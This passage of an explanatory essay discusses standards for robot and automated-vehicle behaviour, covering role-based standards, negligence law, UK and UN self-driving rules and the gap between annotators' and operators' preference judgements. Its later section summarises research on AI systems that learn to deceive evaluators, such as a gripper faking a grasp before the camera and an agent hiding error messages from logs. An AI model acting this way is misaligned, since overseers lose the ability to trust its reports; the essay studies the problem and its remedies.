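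Sobel sets out a challenge from David Enoch, who asked in 2005 why anyone should improve the judge before asking him, and compared the judge to a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch might get wrong. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other. So people who insist on an informed judge seem to assume that there is already a right answer for him to find, in which case his preference isn't what makes it right.

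Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. The testers have no view about which flavour should win, but they have people cleanse their palates between flavours so that each person reacts to the real taste. On his account, the purpose of information is likewise to make sure that a desire responds to the option as it really is.

The two examples apply to different parts of the corridor case. Whether the robot could have stopped in time is a fact, like the time of day, and a careful operator's preference is evidence about it, as a good watch is evidence of the time. How unpleasant the close pass feels is more like the ice cream example, but it depends on the patient's experience, which the operator can only guess at. The operator's preference doesn't make either answer true.

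Giving the operator more information also doesn't change their motives. Shemmer asks what standard an improved self should use when giving advice. If a fully informed man wants leisure for himself and hard labour for his less informed self, the sensible conclusion is that he wants his less informed self to suffer. A theory of well-being can't fix this by requiring him to be benevolent, because a benevolent person is one who promotes well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

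An operator could know everything about the corridor, including how frightened the patient will be, and still send the robot past her because his shift ends in five minutes. His choice would be fully informed but not careful. Defining a careful operator as mindful of others adds a requirement beyond being informed. This doesn't make the standard for robot behaviour circular, but the requirement has to come from something other than what operators happen to want.

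### What the job requires of whoever holds it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose taking the standard for good behaviour from the system's role. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that preferences change over time and adapt to circumstances. This makes preferences a poor final target for a system with a broad job, though they can still be good evidence of the values and norms behind them.

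Annotators usually judge how well a rollout or a piece of text meets some criterion, such as how well a robot achieves its goal. They rarely say what they themselves want. The paper's term for this is a goodness-of-a-kind judgement. Someone who has no use for a bread knife, for example, can still tell a good one from a bad one. On this view, training on preference labels has always taught machines an approximation of a standard, although engineers describe it as learning what people prefer.

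Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should state the standard openly and fit it to the system's role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. The people affected should negotiate these standards, because they are unlikely to agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes. Agreeing on a few requirements is easier, and a machine can learn a limited set of constraints more easily than the preferences of everyone it meets.

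On the role-based reading, the answer in the corridor case no longer depends on the operator's mood, or even on his character. If the agreed standard is that robots give way to anyone using a walking aid, an operator who hates waiting still has to wait, just as a bus driver who hates stopping still has to stop. The standard could also require behaviour that neither available rollout shows, such as the robot announcing itself and letting the patient choose.

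The proposal concerns the machine's role, and only some of a careful operator's duties carry over to it. A porter pushing a medicine trolley can catch a patient's eye, say "after you", and notice that she wants him to go first. A robot that copies his manners may just stand there and block the handrail. But a robot with quick brakes and sensors on every side might safely do things a careful porter would not. So the operator's role suggests what the robot's standard should cover, but somebody still has to rewrite that standard for the machine.

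The proposal also has trouble when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could then use the norms people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation. That brings back much of the difficulty with idealised judges, since someone has to imagine what the improved negotiators would say. They also argue that disagreement matters little when a system barely affects outsiders, because each group can run its own. But a robot in a hospital corridor affects everyone on the ward, since they all have to use the corridor.

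A standard also needs interpreting. "Give way to people who are unsteady" doesn't specify who counts as unsteady, or whether passing half a metre away at a crawl counts as giving way. Engineers would probably settle this by collecting human judgements of examples, so preference labels would still have a role, though a smaller one, as evidence of what the rule means. The paper is framed as a research agenda and claims no decisive argument for any of its theses, which is about right given its evidence. It does show convincingly that the question "which is better?" is incomplete unless it specifies the purpose of what is being judged.

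### The reasonable person

Courts have used a role standard like this for nearly two centuries. In negligence law, a person who injures someone is generally liable if they took less care than a reasonable person would have in their place. Some new laws on automated vehicles use a similar standard, the careful and competent driver. The older negligence cases help distinguish care from several things that look like it.

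An operator can do their honest best and still be careless. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English landowner built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. It caught fire, and the cottages burned too. His lawyers argued that he had acted in good faith and to the best of his judgement. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, because individual judgement varies too much to serve as a rule. The same standard would apply to an operator who sincerely thought half a metre was enough distance.

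Care also requires a certain level of skill. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver, although everyone in the car knew she was neither. But a highly skilled operator can still be careless. Someone who can steer the robot through a ten-centimetre gap may do it because he enjoys it. Skill lets him perform more manoeuvres safely, but he still needs care to choose among them with the patient in mind.

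Average behaviour can also be careless. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and most tugs at the time didn't either. Judge Learned Hand ruled that following common practice was no defence, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Likewise, if engineers average preference data from every operator in a hospital, they get a model of the average operator, including any bad habits that most of them share.

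Finally, care is different from caution alone. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that waiting delays the delivery by 20 seconds, which costs the hospital about 17 pence at £30 an hour. If passing at full speed carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall that does £30,000 of harm, the expected loss is 30 pence, and a careful operator waits. If slowing to a crawl cuts the chance to 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to 3 pence, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the formula doesn't require the robot to stop.

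Courts seldom do this calculation with actual numbers, and it leaves out most of what bothers the patient. In England, she generally can't sue for negligence over a fright that causes no injury or illness. An operator could therefore alarm patients every day and still legally count as a reasonable person. Negligence law gives robot designers a minimum standard, along with the useful idea that a standard of care can require more than people usually do without requiring every possible precaution.

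The reasonable person's opinions also have to come from a judge or jury. English courts spoke of "the reasonable man" for most of the standard's history, and feminist legal scholars have argued that replacing "man" with "person" did not by itself remove the male point of view. Designers who write down what a careful operator would do can make the same mistake by describing what they would do themselves.

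### Why operators may be the wrong people to ask

Nobody can interview an ideal operator, so any experiment will have to use real ones. Choosing skilled and conscientious people helps, but their working conditions will still affect the preferences they report.

Many operators will work under pressure for speed. A quiet room and a full briefing remove the immediate pressure, but perhaps not the long-term effects of working under it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adapt to what their circumstances allow. After two years of delivery targets, an operator may sincerely like a brisk robot and find a hesitant one irritating. More facts would not change his mind, because he isn't misinformed.

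His employer's interests also differ from the patient's. The hospital wants her to be safe, but it also wants the robot to justify its cost. If the hospital alone writes the operator's job description, "what the role requires" may mean keeping to the timetable. A role standard protects the patient only if someone other than the employer helps write it, which is a good reason to have the affected people negotiate the standard, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

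Other operators will be too cautious. An operator is held personally responsible for a collision, while a late painkiller is hard to trace to anyone, so he can protect himself by stopping the robot whenever a person appears. If the robot meets 200 people a day and waits 20 seconds for each, it spends about 67 minutes standing still, often in the way of beds and trolleys. Patients who never see the robot wait longer for their deliveries as a result. A hospital could easily have both kinds of operator, and managers would influence which kind became more common by deciding whether to count late deliveries, collisions or both.

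Operators are more reliable when the question is narrow. They are well placed to say whether a robot passing a patient in a corridor could have stopped if she had stumbled, or whether it was drifting towards her side. We can check their answers with a brake test or a position log. Whether the pass was acceptable also depends on how much the patient minded and how much delay her comfort is worth, and running the robot gives operators no special knowledge of either.

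## How does the law of automated driving define a careful driver?

Lawmakers have already had to decide how careful a self-driving car must be, because it needs permission to use public roads. In Britain and at the United Nations, the standard is a careful human driver. Like the reasonable person in negligence law, this driver represents a role rather than a particular person, so officials still have to define how such a person drives. Their definitions so far include a list of behaviours, the skill needed to start training as a driving examiner, and a set of reaction times.

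### The British Act

Section 2 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. If automated taxis drove as safely as careful drivers but took most of their passengers from buses and trains, traffic would grow and injuries could rise as a result.

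The careful driver affects the final decision only indirectly, through the statement of principles. The minister may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to "an acceptably safe standard" with "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic rules. In judging safety, the minister must have "particular regard" to the statement. The minister must therefore still decide how much risk is acceptable.

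Before writing the statement, the minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve it, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until they do. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. In June 2026, these sections of the Act were not yet in force.

### Why this driver and not another

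The choice goes back to a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. As the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, recounts, the commissions asked the public about three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
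- safer, overall, than the average human driver

The average is the easiest to beat because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers have one crash per million miles and the other ten have 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two. An automated car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would beat the average and still be worse than nine drivers in ten. (These figures are invented.)

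The fault standard is stricter than the first standard in one way, since even careful people occasionally cause a crash. But it can also be more lenient, because a driver who insists on his right of way when somebody pulls out may be blameless in a collision that a more careful driver would have prevented.

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions recommended leaving the choice of standard to the minister. The previous government then proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

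The Act would allow a higher standard, but the current draft sets the level at "equivalent". The Department for Transport argues that careful drivers are already better than average, that the UN rules use the same standard, and that a higher one would delay the cars and any safety benefits they bring. It also objects that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent. This last argument is weak because the department also asked for a definition of careful and competent driving and reports that no clear one emerged.

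The department's evidence on performance mostly compares automated vehicles with the average driver. It cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. A comparison with careful drivers would exclude drunk and distracted ones, which would presumably shrink the gap, though the consultation doesn't estimate by how much.

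### The ten draft principles

The department published its draft in June 2026. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads
2. stay under control and drive smoothly, even when something unexpected happens
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly
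6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users and be considerate around those most at risk, such as children and disabled people
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it operates

Much of the list comes from behaviours that respondents to an earlier call for evidence named. The department received 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Nine came from insurers, seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers, and 11 from safety and road user groups. No disability group replied, although several respondents doubted whether the cars would properly identify wheelchair users or people with mobility aids.

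Principle 10 matters most for anyone training a machine on human judgements. When a developer uses data from human drivers, or compares a vehicle with them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company that trained a car to copy recordings of ordinary traffic would therefore have to account for the drunk, texting and speeding drivers in them.

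This filter is sensible, but it covers only part of what makes a driver careful. It would not have excluded the hospital operators who sent their robot past patients more often on late shifts. They could have been sober, attentive and within the rules, but still in too much of a hurry. The filter would also keep data from a driver who passes a cyclist at the smallest permitted distance every morning.

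The wording also lets developers choose between removing every driver who ever breaks a speed limit, which might leave very few, and removing only the moments of speeding. The second approach keeps much more data, but it also keeps the same people's impatient driving when it is legal.

It is also unclear whether the principle covers preference labels. A recording of someone's steering is plainly data from a human driver, but a label from an annotator who watched two clips of a car may not be, particularly if the annotator has never driven. On a narrow reading, a developer could select its demonstrators carefully and then tune the car on labels from anybody.

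The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In their law firm's response, *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than matching a careful and competent driver. Another respondent, the trade association techUK, supports the standard but wants more guidance and flexible application. The principles are still a draft in October 2026. The department has to analyse the responses and Parliament has to approve the final statement, as techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains.

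### What people take the phrase to mean

The government also paid for a study of how the public understands the careful driver. DG Cities, a consultancy, and two partners held six workshops, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) gives the attendance:

| Place | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
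| Leicester (urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Stirling (semi-urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Acle, Norfolk (rural) | 15 | 11 |

The 84 participants heard from an expert, discussed casualty figures, and sorted descriptions of road incidents. They described careful and competent driving mostly as behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and thinking of other road users. Few thought of it in terms of crash rates. Some rural drivers thought "careful" referred to attitude and "competent" to knowledge of the rules. Some people in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" or "common sense".

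Participants disagreed about how high the standard was. In the Stirling non-drivers' group, some thought it should mean the best 5% of drivers, while one person thought half of all drivers already met it. A driver in Leicester who had been a driving instructor for 22 years suggested an experienced instructor as the benchmark.

Drivers and non-drivers disagreed most about current drivers. Most drivers in all three places thought the majority of UK drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. They said they felt unsafe locally and described frequent crashes and impatient driving, though some wondered whether they remembered bad drivers more vividly than good ones. Casualty figures mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted most drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while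 those who didn't thought it was high.

Drivers' and non-drivers' descriptions of good driving overlapped a lot. Both groups mentioned consideration, obeying rules, anticipation and communication. Drivers also tended to mention being predictable and adaptable, while non-drivers tended to mention attention and a calm temper. Some of the non-drivers' examples clearly came from pedestrians, who wanted drivers to keep away from the pavement, avoid parking on it, and not shout at or intimidate them.

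These differences carried over to the automated car. Rural drivers wanted it to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required this, and not to frustrate other drivers with excessive caution. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted it to go more slowly than human drivers. Rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely, but said it shouldn't overreact to hazards such as birds.

The groups were too small to show what drivers and non-drivers in general believe, and the researchers don't claim that they were large enough. Non-drivers may also differ from drivers in age, health or income, any of which could affect how safe they feel. Still, the study gives a good reason not to let drivers alone define the careful driver.

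The share of those surveyed who thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. In between, facilitators showed participants a chart that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. The researchers conclude that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The later figure therefore measures support among people who had the phrase explained to them, and most of the public will encounter it without that explanation.

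No participant wanted manufacturers to set the standard or to assess themselves against it. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

### Whether matching a careful driver is enough

An earlier DG Cities survey asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated car at different levels of safety. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the results from December 2024:

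| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Most respondents would not get into an automated vehicle that only just met the standard the government has chosen. This suggests that meeting the legal standard would not by itself persuade most potential passengers to ride. It doesn't show that the standard is wrong, since it is a minimum that manufacturers may exceed.

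The answers depend on the standard respondents imagined. Someone who thinks most drivers are careful would picture a lower standard than the Leicester non-drivers did. Respondents also underestimated present risk, guessing on average that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. They were also asked as users, and a person might refuse to ride in such a car but be content to walk beside it, or the reverse.

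Suraci also describes a February 2025 survey that asked about the widespread introduction of automated vehicles. Support was almost twice as high for vehicles that would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as for vehicles that would leave them unchanged. This question is closer to what a legislator has to decide, because it concerns everyone on the road.

### The same driver in the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The draft wording, as quoted by the Department for Transport, calls for safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road.

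The rules needed two votes because they belong to two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not part of that agreement and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

The rules are not yet in force, although news reports described them as adopted. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The text, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, so the rules should enter into force in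 late January 2027.

The countries have also had to consider how a manufacturer would show that its car matches a careful driver. The UK government's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from May, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could compare the car with a reference driver, or they could assess its behaviour. The wider guidance was still in draft at that point, and GRVA's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a revised version for September. (GRVA is the UN working party on automated vehicles.)

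### A careful driver in numbers

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, has been in force since 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its guidance includes a reference driver, a model of an attentive human driver that helps determine which collisions the system should be able to prevent.

When another car cuts in, the model driver notices the danger once that car has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum of 0.774 g (about 7.59 metres per second squared).

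Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 30 km/h starts to move in front of it. The gap between them shrinks at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The model driver would use up the following distance:

- Before braking starts: 8.33 × 1.15 ≈ 9.6 metres
- While braking builds up: (8.33 × 0.6) − (7.59 × 0.6² / 6) ≈ 4.5 metres
- At full braking: 6.06² / (2 × 7.59) ≈ 2.4 metres

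The 6.06 in the last line is the closing speed left when the brakes reach full force. The total is about 16.5 metres. The model driver would avoid the crash if the gap was 18 metres when the danger became noticeable, so the automated car should too. If the gap was 15 metres, the model driver would hit the other car.

This is much more definite than asking drivers to respond to hazards in good time, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. Respondents to the government's call for evidence said that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable perception and response time for human drivers. Using 1.6 seconds instead of the model's 1.15 raises the total stopping distance to about 20.3 metres. If a hazard appeared 18 metres ahead, the model's careful driver would stop in time, but a driver who took the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable would crash.

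A human reference driver may also be too low a standard for a machine. An automated car that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about 9.5 metres to avoid a crash. If a test relied on the reference driver alone, the car could crash at 12 metres and still pass, even though it could easily have prevented the crash.

The model driver only brakes. It cannot show consideration, though consideration is rarely needed on a road without pedestrians or cyclists. In a town, a careful driver might slow down long before a pedestrian came close to danger. The model doesn't cover this kind of care, which matters most to the non-drivers in the workshops.

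### Asking what an examiner would accept

According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. RDW would compare an automated lane keeping system's driving with human driving standards in several categories.

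This definition has the advantage of describing people who exist, so an authority could find out how they drive or ask them to judge a recording. It also sets the standard above an ordinary driving licence without requiring anyone to calculate the average driver's crash rate. However, it describes competence more clearly than care. Who qualifies also depends on what the CBR values in a driver, and people who don't drive can't qualify, even if they regularly cross roads in traffic.

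The agency that runs British driving tests and the country's vehicle approval authority have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes. One workshop participant similarly proposed the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

### What a behavioural standard settles

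Some respondents wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because the evidence would take too long to collect. If careful drivers seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious injury for us to be 95% confident that it did no worse. A pilot with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance, but the minister has to decide before the cars go into service.

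Examiners can check behaviour much earlier, on a track, in simulation or on the road with a safety driver. Under a behavioural standard, a developer also can't defend speeding by saying that most drivers speed, or include a drunk driver's reactions in the human benchmark.

The department goes further and assumes that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible but unproven. A car could pass every test and still fail in a situation no examiner thought to include, and other cars could repeat the failure because the whole fleet might share the fault. The Act requires yearly monitoring, which should eventually reveal such problems. The workshop researchers recommended developing robust measures of outcomes as well, but the draft adds none to the Act's two general aims.

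Much also depends on how people interpret the principles. Suppose a self-driving car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow country lane. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. The car could overtake now with exactly 1.5 metres to spare, or follow for another 40 seconds until the road widens. Both choices are legal, and the car could make either one smoothly and predictably. The cyclist may not want a car to pass that close, or may dislike being followed even more. The drivers queuing behind may lose patience and try something dangerous. An examiner would have to decide which choice was more considerate, and so would an annotator comparing the two rollouts.

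## Why might an annotator choose differently from a careful operator?

An annotator and a careful operator could both want what is best for the cyclist on that country lane and still pick different rollouts. Annotators usually see less than operators, know less about the robot and don't have to live with the results. They may also answer a different question from the one the software assumes, or answer without having a view.

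### What the annotator can see

In the best-known case, from 2017, a simulated gripper learned to sit between the camera and an object, which made OpenAI's evaluators think it was holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

A robot can end up doing this without any intention to fool people. Suppose that a real grasp is worth 10 points and a fake one 0, and that the two look the same on video. An annotator who sees an apparent grasp thinks it is 90% likely to be real and so values the clip at 9. When the robot really tries to grasp, it succeeds 60% of the time and visibly drops the object otherwise. (These numbers are invented.)

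| What the robot does | True average | Average as the annotator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the object | 6 | 5.4 |
| Holds its gripper in front of the object | 0 | 9 |

Training on the annotator's labels would favour the fake grasp. An operator who went to collect the object would notice at once.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, evaluators see part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and value each rollout by its average score under that belief. They then choose between rollouts as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from those values. Software designed as if the evaluators saw everything learns how good a rollout looks to them, which may differ from how good it is.

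The paper defines two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy looks better to evaluators than the best policy does, and they overestimate it more, as with the fake grasp. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the learned policy less than the best policy, but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step. In the hospital corridor, a robot might learn to stop with a visible jolt, because annotators can't tell whether a robot that slows gently has detected the patient.

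Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults if it isn't actually the best and the best policy doesn't look equally good. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a fixed link between events and what evaluators see. In the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software on a computer, and evaluators judge it from a log of the output. The agent can hide error messages, and training rewards it for doing so if the evaluators aren't suspicious enough.

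One remedy is to tell the learning software what the evaluators could see and what they believed about the rest. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, software with this information found the best policy three times and software without it never did, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. But some differences don't affect the labels. If real and fake grasps look identical, even a million choices would show only how much the annotator values an apparent grasp, and many different scores for a real grasp would fit those choices equally well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes up the same approach, but its analysis assumes that engineers can specify a model that covers the evaluators' true beliefs.

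According to Lang and colleagues, the problem would also disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. They call this assumption unrealistic, but it helps explain why an operator might judge the same video better than an annotator. An operator who has watched this gripper miss for a month would not put the chance of a real grasp at 90%.

Ordinary labelling involves milder versions of the gripper problem. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared videos of a simulated robot arm moving cans into bins, then talked through their choices. They said they would consider contact force and power use if they had the information, but neither is visible on video. One participant missed a small collision between a can and the table. In a later study with 42 people, the average participant neither agreed nor disagreed that they might have overlooked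 important details, which seems reasonable because people can't easily tell what they failed to notice.

A limited view can also make good behaviour look bad. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a task in which a block lies outside the view of the robot's camera. An operator standing in the room can see the block and reaches for it with the nearer arm, so the recording shows the action but not the reason for it. The paper is about robots that copy demonstrations, but an annotator watching the recording would also miss the reason. For example, if an operator slows the hospital robot because he hears a bed coming round the corner, the annotator sees only a robot hesitating in an empty corridor.

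The paper recommends that, for tasks like this, operators work through the same camera views that the robot's model receives. This would make their actions easier to explain from the recording, but it would also take away some of the knowledge that made them worth consulting.

### What the annotator thinks the robot can do

Even a perfect view of a clip doesn't show what happens after it ends. Suppose a delivery robot can take shortcut A or route B, and the annotator sees only the first stretch of each. Shortcut A earns 2 points now, then 10 if the robot can handle a narrow passage further on, or 3 if it can't. Route B earns 1 point now and 8 later either way.

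| Who is choosing | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who thinks the robot is able | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1 + 8 = 9 | A |
| Operator who knows it isn't | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 8 = 9 | B |

The two people value every outcome the same, but if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator picks A about 95% of the time and the operator about 2%. Smaller differences in confidence can also change the choice. If someone thinks the robot has probability p of being able, the shortcut is worth 5 + 7p to them, so A is worth more than B when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Someone 65% confident in the robot would choose A, and someone 50% confident would choose B. Engineers who saw only the labels might conclude that the first person cared more about speed.

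*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models how people's preferences depend on their beliefs about what an agent can do. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one well away from it. In the model, people judge each action by how well they expect the car to drive afterwards, so someone who expects it to drive well may prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes may prefer the longer one.

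Annotators shouldn't necessarily imagine the robot as it is today, because it will change with training. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads people to give the labels that produce the best policy achievable by training on the available clips. An operator who knows the present robot well could therefore be too pessimistic. If training would teach the robot to handle the narrow passage, following his preference for B would earn it 9 points a trip instead of 12. If the robot never learns, following the annotator's preference for A would lose it 4 points a trip.

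The researchers also prove a limit on the damage. If the annotator's estimate of an action's value is wrong by δ, the learned policy falls short of the best reachable one by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later points count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point could lose the robot up to 10 points, because it may repeat the resulting bad choice many times. The proof covers a simplified case in which people never answer at random and the robot follows every label.

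To try the idea on a less tidy learner, the researchers used a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid. It gained 200 points at the goal, lost 200 at a cliff, and lost 1 for each ordinary move. They made the robot act at random some of the time, whatever it had learned, and a program generated labels under different assumptions about how often this happened. The average scores after training were:

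| Share of random actions | Labels that assumed the true share | Labels that assumed none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 30% | −3.70 | −4.07 |
| 50% | −7.36 | −8.45 |

For the two clumsiest robots, labels based on the assumption of flawless movement led to paths close to the cliffs, and the robots often fell. Accurate beliefs helped in most cases, but at 10% the wrong assumption worked better than the right one.

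The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect people's choices. They recruited 259 people online. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of the car. The driving was legal in all of them, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other left more room for error.

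People who saw the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we repeatedly picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The control group did not differ significantly from either group, though its answers were closer to those of the people who saw the good driving.

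This is decent evidence that a short video can change people's labels, with some reservations. The analysis used 46 people per group, after attention checks removed many participants, and counted only answers people gave with extreme confidence. The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, not just lowered their opinion of this car. Their written comments suggest it did lower their opinion, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

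In the can-moving study by Lyu and colleagues, one participant similarly changed his judgement, without any prompting. He began by penalising the robot for knocking a can over because he assumed it couldn't pick up a fallen can. After he saw it pick one up, he gave the fault less weight. His earlier labels remained in the data, although he would no longer have defended them.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a robot's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour from time to time. This takes little effort and would give annotators some of what an operator learns at work. But whoever chooses the examples would need to take care, because the experiment also shows that a company could easily get bolder labels by showing only its robot's best drives.

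### What the software takes a choice to mean

The software needs an assumption about how people turn their view of a clip into a choice. The usual one is that they compare partial returns. A clip's partial return is the sum of the points the robot earns within it:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Under this model, the difference between two clips' sums is the gap that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. An alternative is that people compare regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

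regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the robot's highest possible expected total reward from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the highest possible if it takes action a first. The regret of an action is the difference, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), so the best available action has a regret of zero. People who choose by regret tend to pick the clip with less regret.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a lottery. A winning ticket is better than a losing one when judged by partial return, but buying even the winning ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret.

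The two models also differ on the shortcut. If the clips end before the later points arrive, partial return favours A by 2 to 1, whether or not the robot can handle the passage. Regret does depend on that ability. A's regret is 0 and B's is 3 if the robot can handle the passage, but A's is 4 and B's is 0 if it can't.

A robot can learn the wrong behaviour when annotators choose clips for reasons its training software doesn't model. Suppose a clip shows the hospital robot braking early for a patient and ends before they meet. An annotator might prefer it because braking was a wise decision. Software built on the assumption that annotators judge clips by partial return, the total reward within the clip, can only attribute the choice to what the clip shows, so it may learn to score slow driving highly everywhere.

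People seem inclined to judge by regret without being told to. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), researchers trained software on human choices about a simulated delivery task. Software that assumed regret and software that assumed partial return both did well with large sets of labels, but with small sets, the software that assumed regret reached near-optimal behaviour more often.

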